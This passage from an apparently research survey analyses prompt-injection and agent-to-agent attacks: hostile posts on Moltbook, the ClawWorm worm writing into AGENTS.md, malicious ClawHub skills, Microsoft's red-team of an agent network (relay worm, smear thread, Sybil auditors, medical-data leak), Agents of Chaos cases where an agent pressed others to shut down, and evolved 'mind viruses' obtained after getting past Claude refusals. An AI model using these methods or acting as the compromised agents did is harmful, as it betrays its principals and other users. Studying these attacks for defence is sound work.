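*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists three further gaps: trust in the user's initial prompt, manipulation of the output, and side channels, which leak information indirectly. The first gap applies to the summary buttons that Microsoft found, because CaMeL would trust their text as the user's own request.

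### Labels from another company

A company that runs all of its agents can make every harness carry labels. Reid and colleagues distinguish this case from one in which several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and from another in which agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. They argue that a single organisation has less control in the second case, and less still in the third.

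An agent that receives a label from another company has no guarantee that the label is accurate. It can ignore such labels and treat everything from outside as untrusted. This is safe, but it gives a regular supplier's invoice the same label as a stranger's review. The agent can instead accept labels from selected partners, but then a compromised partner can mark hostile text as trusted. Multi-CaMeL doesn't solve this problem because it covers only teams arranged as a tree, with a single user at the top. Agents of different companies often deal with each other as equals, and each has its own principal.

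### False content that triggers no forbidden action

A text can be false even when its label correctly records that it came from a trusted source. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) makes this point about an agent's memory, where false entries that contain nothing suspicious pass the filter and compete with true ones for retrieval. Ranking trusted sources higher can reduce the damage, but it also lowers the rank of true information from untrusted sources.

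Some attacks need no forbidden action. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary, which FIDES allows because the planner still takes the steps the user asked for. The fake agreement between web pages that Chen and colleagues tested would also get through. All the pages are untrusted, the agent only answers a question, and the harm occurs when the user buys the product. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* excludes biased answers from its guarantee, and its defense shows users the source instead.

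A user can also delegate the decision to an untrusted document. If Anna asks her agent to pay the bill in a file, a strict policy blocks the payment even when the bill is real, while a loose policy lets anyone who can edit the file redirect the payment. In one of the two injections that counted as successes against CaMeL, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a document. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four independently designed systems had trouble with the same small set of cases, and suggests that this is a limit of tracking information flow rather than a flaw in any one system.

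## Early 2026: Attacks on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents

CaMeL and FIDES try to keep strangers' text away from the part of an agent that chooses its actions. OpenClaw instead puts everything it reads into one context. In late January 2026, thousands of agents, many of them running on OpenClaw, began reading strangers' posts on Moltbook, a new social network. Several teams have counted the hostile posts there, but there is much less evidence on whether agents obeyed those posts or passed them on to other agents.

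### An agent that checks its feed every 30 minutes

OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, runs on the user's own computer. It can run commands, edit files and send messages on more than 50 platforms. According to *AgentWorm*, over 40,000 copies were active in April 2026. Besides SOUL.md and MEMORY.md, the harness loads AGENTS.md, which contains working rules and steps for the start of each session. The harness does not check who last changed these files. By default, the model alone decides whether to make a tool call.

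OpenClaw also wakes up on a timer, called the heartbeat, so it can act without a request from its user. An agent joins Moltbook by installing a skill with instructions to add the site to its heartbeat. According to Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, the agent then downloads a file of instructions from Moltbook every 30 minutes and follows them to fetch the 15 newest posts in its own feed, the 15 newest on the whole site and the ten most popular. An agent that can read its owner's mail and run programs therefore reads dozens of strangers' posts per visit, usually with nobody watching. Whoever controls Moltbook's server could also change the instructions for every agent that follows the file.

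### 15,915 attacks, by one definition

Moltbook looks like Reddit. Agents write posts, comment and vote in communities called submolts, and people are only supposed to read. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covers the nine days from 28 January to 5 February, when 27,269 agents produced 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. Software that searched for typical patterns flagged 15,915 attacks.

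Of these, 61.5% were API injections, which are ready-made commands that an agent could run, for example to upvote a post or follow an account. Another 31.9% were social engineering, meaning attempts to persuade the reader to do something, and 3.7% were prompt injections.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that social engineering worked far better than prompt injection, mainly because the four highest-scoring posts were all social engineering, presented as philosophy about AI "awakening". The scores are weak evidence that agents liked these posts, because the top post had 730,718 upvotes, about 27 times the number of agents in the data, and another post contained working code for exploiting a flaw in the voting system. The scores also don't show whether agents did what the posts asked.

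The small share of prompt injection also depends on how the software sorted the attacks. The software labeled about 590 cases as prompt injection, but a separate scan in the same paper found 5,105 attempts to manipulate agents, some of which used well-known phrases for overriding their instructions. One of the paper's examples of prompt injection is the post about the voting flaw, which is closer to an ordinary software exploit.

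### Why counts range from 2.6% to 19%

Three other studies measured how much of Moltbook's content was hostile. *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) searched the posts from the first few days for instructions planted for AI readers. *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to grade posts on a five-level scale whose top two levels were manipulative and malicious. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026), a student paper, searched two samples for keywords.

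| Researchers | Material | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 posts | Instructions planted for agents | 2.6% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 44,376 posts | Malicious posts | 1.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues | the same posts | Manipulative posts | 6.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 483,065 posts and comments | Seven kinds of attack | 3.3% |
| Keane, larger sample | 137,014 posts and comments | Seven kinds of injection | 10.1% |
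| Keane, first sample | 47,735 posts and comments | Seven kinds of injection | 18.9% |

(The 3.3% comes from dividing the attacks by all posts and comments. Zhang and colleagues give about 4%.)

Much of the gap comes from definitions. Keane counted embedded advertising as injection, while Riegler and Gautam used a narrower category. About two thirds of the injections in the first sample were attempts to give the reader a new identity, which the software detected by phrases such as "you are now". Agents on Moltbook wrote constantly about their own identity, so some of these matches may be harmless.

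The measured share of attacks also depends on when the posts were collected. Jiang and colleagues found that in one hour on 31 January, 66.7% of posts were harmful in some way. They also found that one agent had published 4,535 near-identical posts, about a tenth of their collection, sometimes less than ten seconds apart. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 posts, of which 30, or 3%, contain an injection. If a single script adds 200 more injections that afternoon, the share rises to 19%, though there is only one more attacker.

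Keane attributes the difference between the two samples to one account, moltshellbroker, which produced 27% of the injections in the first sample and only 3.1% in the larger one. But the paper's own figures don't fit this. It reports 4,209 injections among 47,735 items in the first sample, which is 8.8%, not 18.85%. The larger sample was also supposed to extend the first, yet 3.1% of its injections is about 430, fewer than the 1,137 the account already had in the first. The 18.85% figure is probably a mistake, and the two samples probably agree fairly well at 9% to 10%.

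Prolific accounts did affect the other counts. In Riegler and Gautam's data, one account wrote 60 of the 506 posts with injections, and 59 of them were duplicates. Another account wrote 17 of the 28 comments with API commands. Tran (2026) writes in *Lessons from Moltbook* that a single actor was responsible for most of the prompt injection, but that is true only of the comments with API commands.

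### Wallet theft, and agents that warned others

Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes a two-stage attempt to steal cryptocurrency. An account first posted a complaint that its owner mistreated it, and claimed to be publishing the key to the owner's wallet in revenge. The complaint was meant to draw other agents to the account's other posts. Those posts contained text, disguised as critical instructions, telling agents to create a skill that transfers money without asking for confirmation.

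An agent with access to a wallet could have lost its owner's money this way. Zenity Labs did not verify that any agent did, or establish who was behind the account.

Some agents recognised the attack. One explained in the comments how it worked, and others warned readers not to process the post or pointed out that it might spread like a worm. Agents also exposed a milder trick, a post that opened by claiming it was already popular so that others would upvote it.

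Such warnings were a minority of the replies. Zhang and colleagues classified 7.5% of replies to attack posts as defensive and 4.9% as compliant, while 17.0% discussed the post as philosophy. Most of the rest were neutral. The 4.9% doesn't measure how often agents obeyed, because an agent can write that it will follow an account and never do so, or follow it without writing anything.

SecurityWeek's *Security Analysis of Moltbook Agent Network* reports similar attempts seen by the security company Permiso. Agents told other agents to delete their own accounts, promoted schemes to drive up the price of a cryptocurrency, claimed authority they didn't have and shared jailbreaks. According to Permiso, some of the attacking agents had instructions to do this. A researcher at the security company Tenable, who joined Moltbook posing as a bot, saw no sign that anyone was compromising bots in bulk,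 but found it hard to tell bots from people.

### A harmless link that agents followed

The best evidence that agents on Moltbook obey posts comes from an experiment Zenity Labs ran on the live site. The researchers published posts with a link to their own server, which recorded each visitor's internet address. In less than a week, it logged over 1,600 visits from more than 1,000 addresses in over 70 countries.

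The researchers had more trouble getting agents to see their posts than getting them to click. Cryptocurrency spam pushed new posts out of view within minutes, and some popular posts had stayed at the top for more than 17 days. Moltbook limited how often an account could post and suspended one of the researchers' accounts for repeating a text. So the researchers registered more accounts, had software reword the text for each post, and upvoted their own posts.

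The researchers chose the wording by testing posts in a laboratory. They replaced one post in a saved copy of the feed with their own, then gave the feed to agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. The agents mostly ignored simple prompt injections and skipped posts that looked like spam. They responded better to a story, such as an account of auditing a network of agents, especially if the story ended with an open question or mentioned skills and heartbeats.

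Opening a link is a small request, since agents browse the web as part of their ordinary work, and an agent that opened this page might still have refused to transfer money. The experiment gives no success rate because nobody knows how many agents read the posts and ignored the link. The number of internet addresses may also differ from the number of agents, since one agent can use several addresses and several agents can share one. Zenity Labs reports over 1,000 agents in its results but hundreds in its conclusion.

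Other agents then published their own variations of the posts. The attack may have begun to spread this way, but Zenity Labs does not report whether the variations still contained the link or whether anybody acted on them.

### The search for a second hop

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) looked directly for onward spread. The paper is mainly about instructions evolved in the laboratory, some of which the researchers tested on a simulated copy of Moltbook, but an appendix examines 1.4 million real posts published up to 18 March 2026.

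The researchers first removed every post that mentioned a token called mbc-20, the subject of a long spam campaign, which halved the collection. A keyword search for requests to repost something, change SOUL.md or ignore earlier instructions left about 35,000 posts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged which of these were real attempts to spread an idea or instruction, leaving about 2,000 posts by roughly 400 authors.

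For each attempt, the researchers looked for later posts with the same links or unusual words, the same run of ten words, or a similar overall meaning. All three methods found much the same groups of posts. One account or a handful had written most of the posts in each group, although every group at first looked like a successful outbreak.

In the clearest case, posts invited agents to post in a submolt called askmoltys, add the full invitation to all their future posts, and save this rule in their memory. Seven accounts that posted at nearly the same times produced most of the traffic. Some other agents obeyed the invitation and spread it, but their posts stopped soon after the seven accounts did. The posts would have continued without those accounts if each agent that obeyed had infected more than one other on average (a reproduction number above 1).

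Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion, was a partial exception, because activity continued for a while after its main promoter slowed down. Its posts included a command to install a package that replaced an agent's SOUL.md and memory with the religion's own versions. But fewer than ten posts with that command came from other agents, and people who found it funny may have spread it themselves.

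Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude from what they call a rough analysis that probably no such idea spread successfully from agent to agent on Moltbook. Their keyword search covered only public posts, so it would miss an agent that changed its files silently or passed on an instruction by private message. It would also miss posts with unfamiliar wording. Still, a large outbreak that relied on public posts would have been hard to overlook, unless it was part of the mbc-20 campaign, which the researchers excluded.

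### Agents, scripts and people

Moltbook claimed to have 1.5 million agents. The security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone, with records showing about 17,000 human owners. Roytburg (2026) reports that this is an average of 88 agents per person and that the site had no real safeguards against mass registration. Fortune (2026) adds that nothing on the site distinguished an AI from a simple script.

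Most of the registered accounts, which averaged 88 per owner, were probably idle. Zhang and colleagues counted only 27,269 agents that posted over nine days, fewer than two for each of the 17,000 owners. But some owners ran large groups. In the same study, 13.7% of agents showed signs of central coordination, such as numbered names or identical posts. One text about a cryptocurrency appeared 2,411 times under 136 names.

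Even a real agent's post may be a person's words, since an owner can dictate a post and OpenClaw will publish it exactly as written, according to Zenity Labs. Outsiders could also have posted as any agent while the database was open. SecurityWeek reports that Wiz found a key that allowed both reading and writing. Moltbook's developer fixed the flaw soon after Wiz reported it.

Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, and inferred that people operated most agents interactively. That is plausible, but autonomous agents running on laptops could produce the same pattern, because they stop when their owners close the lid.

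For these reasons, nobody can say what share of the attacks on Moltbook AIs devised themselves. *No Agent's Land*, an essay about a study by the company 10a Labs, reports that the study found a few actors spreading hostile instructions across many agents. These actors may well be people posting through agents. Whoever wrote the posts, they still tested how the agents that read them would respond to hostile instructions.

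### ClawWorm: three routes into AGENTS.md

In March 2026, researchers built the kind of worm that the search on Moltbook had failed to find. *AgentWorm* describes this worm, ClawWorm. The researchers tested it on several unmodified copies of OpenClaw, which ran on one isolated machine and could communicate only through a simulated chat.

An infected agent tries to get another agent to copy the attack text into its own AGENTS.md. One part of the text goes into the steps for starting a session, so the victim carries out a harmful task every time it restarts. A second part is a rule for group chats that makes the victim pass the text on. The text reaches the victim through a web page, a skill or a direct message.

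The researchers tested each route with three harmful tasks: collecting information about the computer, wasting its resources and fetching further orders from the attacker. They used five models and ran 50 trials of each combination of route, task and model, for a total of 2,250. On average, the victim changed its AGENTS.md in 77% of trials, carried out the task after a restart in 69% and passed the text on in 73%. All three happened in 63%. Some agents spread the worm without carrying out the task, so a filter that blocks only harmful commands would not stop it.

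| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| Average | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Skills worked best, probably because an agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions. The rate may be somewhat too high because the researchers had installed the skill packages in advance. None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

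Passing the text on in a chat doesn't by itself infect the next agent, so the researchers also ran 90 chains of up to five hops. The average chain reached 4.8 hops with skills, 4.1 with web pages and 3.0 with direct messages. Web pages and skills stay the same from hop to hop, but a model rewords a direct message each time, which weakens it. For example, an order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a colleague. In every trial, text saved in AGENTS.md was still there after five restarts because the agents never removed it.

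Differences between the laboratory and Moltbook may explain why the worm worked so well in tests but no worm was found on the site. The laboratory attacker had up to three attempts to persuade each victim, with up to eight turns of conversation. Retries helped a lot against some models, raising the success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%. Such long exchanges were almost absent on Moltbook, where 88.8% of comments answered the post directly and only 0.09% were replies to replies or deeper. The site's agents also ran on an unknown mix of models, and its rule against duplicate posts, though unevenly enforced, hinders anything that copies itself word for word.

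OpenClaw already includes a sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer. When the researchers turned it on, the worm failed completely. None of the publicly available OpenClaw configurations they examined had the controls that would break the cycle of infection. Adapted versions of the attack worked about as well on Hermes, a separately developed agent, so the weakness is not specific to OpenClaw's code.

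### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawWorm can spread through skills, which OpenClaw users get in practice from ClawHub, a marketplace where anyone can publish them. According to *AgentWorm*, ClawHub automatically scans skills for malware but doesn't require human review, and an installed skill has all the agent's permissions. Jiang and colleagues also note that skills often run without a sandbox.

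According to SecurityWeek, the security companies Permiso and Koi found many malicious skills on ClawHub, including some that installed malware or stole users' data. Tran says hundreds of skills contained malware, and mentions theft of wallet keys and of passwords saved in browsers.

These skills are in one way more dangerous than hostile posts, which have to persuade the model. A skill that contains a program can do its damage as soon as the agent runs it, even if the model would have refused a plain request to steal passwords. Prompt injection defences that make the model more suspicious therefore help little. Scanning the code before installation and running it in a sandbox are better suited, as they are for other software.

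The published skills are also evidence of attempted attacks, in this case by whoever uploaded them. SecurityWeek and Tran do not report how many installations or victims there were. Neither describes an infected agent recommending a malicious skill to another agent, as happened in the ClawWorm tests.

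## Spring 2026: Security tests on live networks of agents

On Moltbook, researchers could search public posts, but they rarely knew who had written a post or what an agent did after reading it. On a private network, they can start an attack themselves and trace it through the logs. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026), published on 30 April, describes four such attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents. In February, twenty researchers had tried to break a group of six agents.

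### The platform and its safeguards

Each agent on Microsoft's platform acted for a person. Like an OpenClaw agent, it had a heartbeat that woke it every few minutes. The agents posted on a forum, exchanged direct messages, scheduled meetings and traded goods for a currency. They ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and variants of GPT-5. They had been active for weeks and had built up histories, contacts and reputations, unlike the agents in Microsoft's simulated Magentic Marketplace.

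The platform already had some safeguards. Agents voted on each other's posts, and an agent with a low score lost access to certain tools. Agents also had to wait 30 minutes between posts, and the platform limited their use of tools.

Microsoft Research doesn't report how many times it tried each attack or which models the victims ran on. The results show that the attacks can work, but not how often, and success against an older model such as GPT-4o would be weak evidence that they work on current ones. Microsoft was also attacking its own sandboxed platform, so the tests aren't evidence that outsiders attack such networks.

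### A worm that came back to its first victim

In the first attack, the researchers sent one agent a message framed as a relay game. They asked the agent to look up its principal's private wallet data, send the data back, choose another agent from the directory and forward the instructions to it.

The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each one gave up its data and picked the next target. After six hops, it returned to the first agent, which passed it on again. The message circulated for more than twelve minutes and stopped only when the agents reached their action limits. By then it had caused over 100 model calls, all charged to the victims' principals.

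Huang and colleagues later wrote that single malicious messages had spread through more than 100 agents in this environment. The original report describes only six victims, so Huang and colleagues may have mistaken the number of agents on the platform for the number affected.

The worm moved in a line because each agent forwarded it to one other, which kept the reproduction number at or below 1. If the message had instructed each agent to forward it to two others, the number of new infections could have doubled at every hop while uninfected agents remained.

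A test of one agent could have revealed that it hands over wallet data when a peer asks. The test would have missed the loop, which caused much of the cost, because a message can return to an agent only if other agents pass it on.

### 299 comments about an innocent agent

In the second attack, the researchers persuaded an agent with a good reputation to post a false warning that another agent was behaving suspiciously. They then nudged a few more agents to upvote the post and comment on it, while the attacker itself posted nothing.

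The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents. The agent that posted the warning wrote 108 of them, and the other 41 averaged fewer than five each. Some agents invented supporting evidence, such as a claim that the target had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

The person behind the first agent had neither written nor approved the warning, and nothing in the thread pointed to the attacker. Because a low score restricts an agent's tools, such a campaign could also have limited what the target could do, though Microsoft Research does not mention this happening.

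Commenting on a security warning is normal for an agent on a forum, so a test of a single agent might find nothing wrong, or at most one invented detail. The campaign grew because each comment made the thread more visible and gave the next agent what looked like more evidence to agree with.

### Three auditors who were one attacker

Some agents check with others before acting on a request. The third attack exploited this by using the Sybil technique, in which one attacker poses as several independent parties. The researchers registered three agents with official-sounding names, which required only the standard sign-up. Each wrote to the victim about the same invented audit, in different words, and named the other two as colleagues who could confirm it.

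A little arithmetic shows why this is persuasive. Suppose an agent puts the odds that the audit is real at 1 to 10, and a message from an auditor is three times as likely if it is real as if it isn't. If three auditors write independently, the odds become

(1/10) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/10

which is a probability of about 73%. But if one person wrote all three messages, the second and third add almost nothing. The odds should stay near 3 to 10, or 23%.

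Microsoft Research says "many" agents complied but gives no number. One received all three messages within eight seconds and answered with the names of five agents it had exchanged private messages with, a summary of each conversation, and timestamps. Another added text from the attacker to its own system prompt, where it could influence everything the agent did afterwards. A third said it had already verified the request, but the logs contained no sign of this.

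Some agents refused, one of them saying that "a chorus is not a credential". Chen and colleagues had found the same weakness in search agents, which believed several web pages from one source more readily than a single page.

A tester who sends one false request to one agent would miss this attack. On that test, an agent that looks for confirmation might even score better than one that decides alone. The tester could imitate all three auditors, but would have to think of the attack first.

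False corroboration also occurs outside laboratories. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a system for AI agents on blockchains in which feedback determines each agent's reputation score. On the Ethereum blockchain, some agents had received both ordinary feedback and feedback that the researchers attributed to Sybil accounts. Without the suspected Sybil feedback, these agents' median score was 15.9 points lower. The inflation was concentrated on agents that offered actual services, which customers are most likely to choose. On the Base blockchain, the false feedback was less targeted. These findings are evidence that scores were manipulated, not that agents took over other agents, and they depend on the researchers having identified the Sybil accounts correctly.

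### A go-between and a medical schedule

In the fourth attack, a person had entrusted an agent with sensitive details, including a disability accommodation and a medical schedule. The attacker never contacted this agent, but told a second agent that its role was to be the first agent's "onboarding buddy", ask about the first agent's setup, and report back.

The second agent turned this short instruction into a friendly introduction and a set of questions. Within five messages, the first agent had disclosed the accommodation, the schedule, a preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact. The second agent passed all of this to the attacker.

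Rewording weakened ClawWorm when it spread by direct message, but here it made the attack stronger. The go-between wrote a better request than the attacker had, and its version didn't show where the request came from. Provenance labels could have preserved that information if the platform had stored them separately from the text.

Testing the first agent alone might well have shown that it shares medical details with a polite stranger. That test would not have included the second agent, which leaked none of its own principal's data and appeared to be helping a colleague. Only someone who saw both conversations would have recognised an attack. In similar cases, agents sent invented security alerts to their principals, so the attacker also reached people it had never contacted.

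### Caution spread too

A few agents became more careful without specific instructions. One began to post regular warnings about suspicious content, though its system prompt contained only a general instruction to protect its principal's private data. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the top posts. Other agents later used the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before.

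Microsoft Research concludes that the norm spread through the network and made it more resistant to attacks. That is plausible, but the researchers had no comparable network without the manifesto, so the agents may have refused for other reasons. For example, their own earlier conversations might have helped them recognise an attack.

Relying on such norms is also risky, because agents that quickly adopt warnings from a network's top posts can adopt false ones. The smear campaign too began with a security warning, and the agents that spread it may have thought they were being careful.

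### Hop limits, rate limits, quarantine and logs

Microsoft Research proposed several measures to slow attacks down and make them traceable, but did not test them. It also recommended training models to treat messages from other agents as untrusted, and checking whether several sources are really independent.

A hop limit caps how many times agents can forward a message. With a limit of three, the worm would have reached at most four agents, including the one the attacker wrote to. But the limit works only if the platform recognises each forwarded copy as the same message. The go-between wrote a new message, so a platform that compares texts would have restarted the count. That attack also needed only one go-between, and a limit strict enough to stop it would prevent agents from passing on any request.

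A rate limit caps how many messages an agent can send in a given time. Suppose an infected agent sends a message every two minutes, one message in ten infects its reader, and somebody cleans up the agent after an hour. The agent sends 30 messages and infects three others on average. If it can send only one message every 15 minutes, it sends four and infects an average of 0.4 others, so the outbreak dies out. Without the cleanup, the limit would only slow the worm down. The limit also delays legitimate messages. Microsoft's platform already had a 30-minute delay between posts, but the delay evidently did not apply to the messages that carried the worm.

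Quarantine, which cuts suspected agents off from the rest of the network, would suit the worm better than the smear campaign. Each of the worm's victims does something clearly wrong, while most of the 42 agents in the smear campaign had only responded to a popular thread. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes the same problem in markets, where trading agents react to prices set by other agents' trades. Uncompromised agents can spread harm by reacting to those prices, so isolating compromised agents can't stop it. The paper suggests circuit breakers, which pause trading. The equivalent on a forum would be to freeze the thread.

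Message logs record which agent told what to whom. They would have linked the attacker to the go-between, though perhaps only after the medical details had leaked. They also collect every principal's private conversations in one place, which gives attackers a new target.

Microsoft can introduce all of these measures because it runs the whole platform, which nobody does in the open environments that Reid and colleagues describe.

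### Six agents and twenty researchers

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran a less controlled test in *Agents of Chaos*. They set up six OpenClaw agents, each on its own virtual machine with an email account and access to the chat platform Discord. Four (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on the open model Kimi K2.5 and shared one Discord server. The other two (Doug and Mira) ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave in any way they could think of.

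The paper presents eleven case studies of failures and five attempts that did not go as planned. It gives no failure rates, because the researchers aimed to find weaknesses and one example is enough to prove that a weakness exists. They also did not record every unsuccessful attempt.

The agents were easier to attack than carefully configured agents would be, because they could run any command on their machines, rewrite their own instructions, and talk directly with people other than their owners. Such access goes against OpenClaw's security recommendations. The owners had agreed to the tests, and people initiated most of the agents' actions.

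### The constitution that Ash shared

The clearest case of one agent extending an attack to another began when a researcher who was not Ash's owner persuaded Ash to help him write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved only a link to the document in its memory file, and the researcher could edit the document at any time. Someone checking the memory file would not have seen the document's text.

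The researcher then added holidays to the constitution, with rules for how agents should behave on them. On one holiday, Ash was supposed to make other agents shut themselves down. When he asked it to follow the constitution, Ash refused about half the time. Like the attackers that Nasr and colleagues built, he learned from the target's answers. He reworded the text after each refusal, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and eventually Ash complied in every case.

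Ash sent manipulative emails to Flux to get it to shut down. It also removed people from the server because the constitution listed them as banned. When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash gave Jarvis the link and explained the document without being told to. The attacker could then reach a second agent by editing the same page, but Shapira and colleagues don't report that Jarvis acted on the constitution.

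The first version of the paper omitted the refusals and said that Ash "readily complied" with the holidays. The correction matters because an attack that needs several rewordings gives the agent's owner more chances to notice it.

### Conversations that went wrong

In another case, a researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages and always ask a follow-up question. Shapira and colleagues at first reported that the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. According to the revised version, the agents stopped by themselves after about an hour. In that time they designed a protocol for working together and wrote a skill for it, which nobody had requested.

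Flux also got into a conversation with itself on Discord. It mistook its own messages for those of a second copy and publicly posted its source code to compare the two. The confusion lasted about six minutes. Ash worked out what was happening but did not step in.

After the two weeks, a researcher tested whether agents would spread accusations against a person. She changed her Discord name to that of Ash's owner and opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the suspicious requests she had made elsewhere. She claimed that a man was planning violence and told Ash to warn everyone. Ash emailed all its contacts, and within minutes several people in the laboratory asked her about the message. Ash also tried to publish the accusation on Moltbook, but the site had suspended its account for an unrelated reason. This case shows only that one agent will broadcast a false accusation.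 In the smear campaign that Microsoft tested, other agents also added to the false claim.

### What the agents refused

More obvious attacks failed. One researcher asked an agent to publish a fake system update on Moltbook containing encoded instructions for other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address and spread a false alarm. The agent decoded the text, recognised it as an attempt to steal data and refused. It also refused when the instructions came in an image, and it rejected more than 14 variations of another attack that used fake administrator tags.

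Doug and Mira resisted an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They were right, but they checked the claim poorly, by asking the owner's Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the story had been true. Each agent then took the other's agreement as further confirmation, although two agents that rely on one source provide no more evidence than one. The three false auditors exploited the same mistake.

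Doug and Mira also made a cautious rule of their own. A researcher had asked each of them to move a file. Doug had refused, but Mira had complied. When their owner reminded them to handle their email, both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned that the researcher was probing their systems. Mira agreed and said it would refuse such requests in future. But Shapira and colleagues found no record of the rule in Mira's memory files, so Mira may not have followed it in later sessions.

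## Summer 2026: Instructions evolved to spread between agents, and what stops them

An unsaved rule like Mira's disappears when the session ends. An instruction can keep spreading through a population of agents only if they save it, read it again later and pass it on. In August 2026, Papadopoulos and colleagues described using an evolutionary search to find instructions that get agents to do all three. They call such an instruction a mind virus, meaning an idea or goal that causes agents to spread it once they adopt it. Morris II relied on an email program to deliver its copies, but a mind virus has to persuade each agent to send it. Other researchers that year focused on the saving step, which they call memory poisoning.

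### How the search works

The language model Kimi K2.5 first writes nine texts meant to make agents do a certain task and pass the text on. The researchers give each text to one agent, let that agent meet a second one, and let the second meet a third. A judge model awards points when an agent tries to persuade the next one, saves the text or carries out the task. The three highest-scoring texts survive. For each one, Kimi reads the transcript of its most successful run, looks for weaknesses and writes three variations. The search usually runs for up to 14 generations.

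A mediocre text can get a perfect score by luck, because the search runs each text only a few times and counts the best run. The researchers therefore retested the winners over five hops, usually with 20 meetings per hop.

Kimi wrote the texts because Claude models refused to. Late in the project, the researchers got around that refusal and had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, revise one text at a time. Claude Code found a text that persuaded Claude Haiku 4.5 to delete a user's files and spread the instruction. Kimi's search had not found one that did both.

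### A coding team of six

In the first setting, six agents shared a computer and a list of programming tasks. One agent started with an evolved text as its system prompt and could only send messages. The other five had ordinary instructions and could also edit files and run commands. Each agent had 30 turns.

The texts promoted one of four ideas: the welfare of whales, the welfare of AI systems, world dominance by one country, or the supremacy of AI over people. At the end, the researchers told the agents that their context was about to disappear and gave them a last turn to write to MEMORY.md. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored each memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infected. Retelling a story about whales scored a 1. To score a 3, the agent had to adopt the cause, for instance by designing a conservation tool.

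This test is strict, but it depends on the agent using its memory. DeepSeek V3.2 appeared to resist the AI welfare text, but the researchers think it just failed to write to the file.

The two benign ideas spread on the other models. AI supremacy spread on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. This difference may be partly due to how the researchers produced the harmful texts. They evolved them only on Gemini 3 Flash, after every attempt on Haiku 4.5 had failed, so the other models received texts adapted to Gemini 3 Flash.

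Infected Gemini agents dropped their programming tasks, wrote scripts to copy the text into other files and discussed "purging" agents that had not joined. More dangerous actions were rare. In one of 20 trials, an agent tried to contact the service that holds the cloud machine's settings.

Far fewer agents adopted the idea when the first agent could message only one teammate, which could then message the rest, because the idea usually failed to spread from that teammate to the others. Much of the spread in the fully connected team therefore came from one persistent agent persuading five others, which is weak evidence that an idea can spread by itself.

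### Meetings that the agents forget

The second setting tests onward spread directly. Two agents, each on its own computer, can exchange messages for ten turns. The harness then wipes their contexts, leaving only their files. Each clean agent starts with an empty MEMORY.md and the default SOUL.md from OpenClaw. A judge model counts a clean agent as infected if its files end up containing the message and instructions likely to make it spread the message at its next meeting. The infected agents then meet new clean agents, and the researchers discard the rest.

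Four evolved texts each gave agents a different task: create a file advertising an invented cryptocurrency, secretly mark the files in a code project, delete a user's files, or install a program from an unknown source. All four spread on both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the infection rate stayed roughly constant after a small drop at the second hop. The texts made the tasks sound useful. The deletion text, for example, described the files as rubbish left by a previous user.

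Harmful texts still spread less easily. A text for stealing secrets never spread on Haiku 4.5, though it had some success on Gemini 3 Flash. Harmful ideologies also failed to spread on Haiku 4.5 in this setting.

GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the four tasks as Haiku 4.5, although it had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted strongly, but less when its SOUL.md was empty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put a text directly into its SOUL.md, it removed the text and warned the other agent. The researchers also failed to evolve harmless tasks that would spread on Sonnet 4.6, apparently because the model treats self-copying instructions as harmful in themselves.

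### Why infection in SOUL.md spreads better

Infected agents differed in where they had saved the message:

| Where the agent saved it | Share of infected agents | Infected the next agent | Failed to pass it on | Next agent did not accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Because SOUL.md is part of the system prompt, the agent sees the message as soon as it wakes up and reads it as part of its own instructions. It has to open the other files itself, and it often overlooks or dismisses what they contain. Most of the gap comes from how often agents tried to spread the message, which was about 77% of the time when it was in SOUL.md and 31% when it was in another file. Once an agent tried, the success rates were closer, at about 71% and 55%.

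These rates also give an estimate of the reproduction number. The average rate across both groups is

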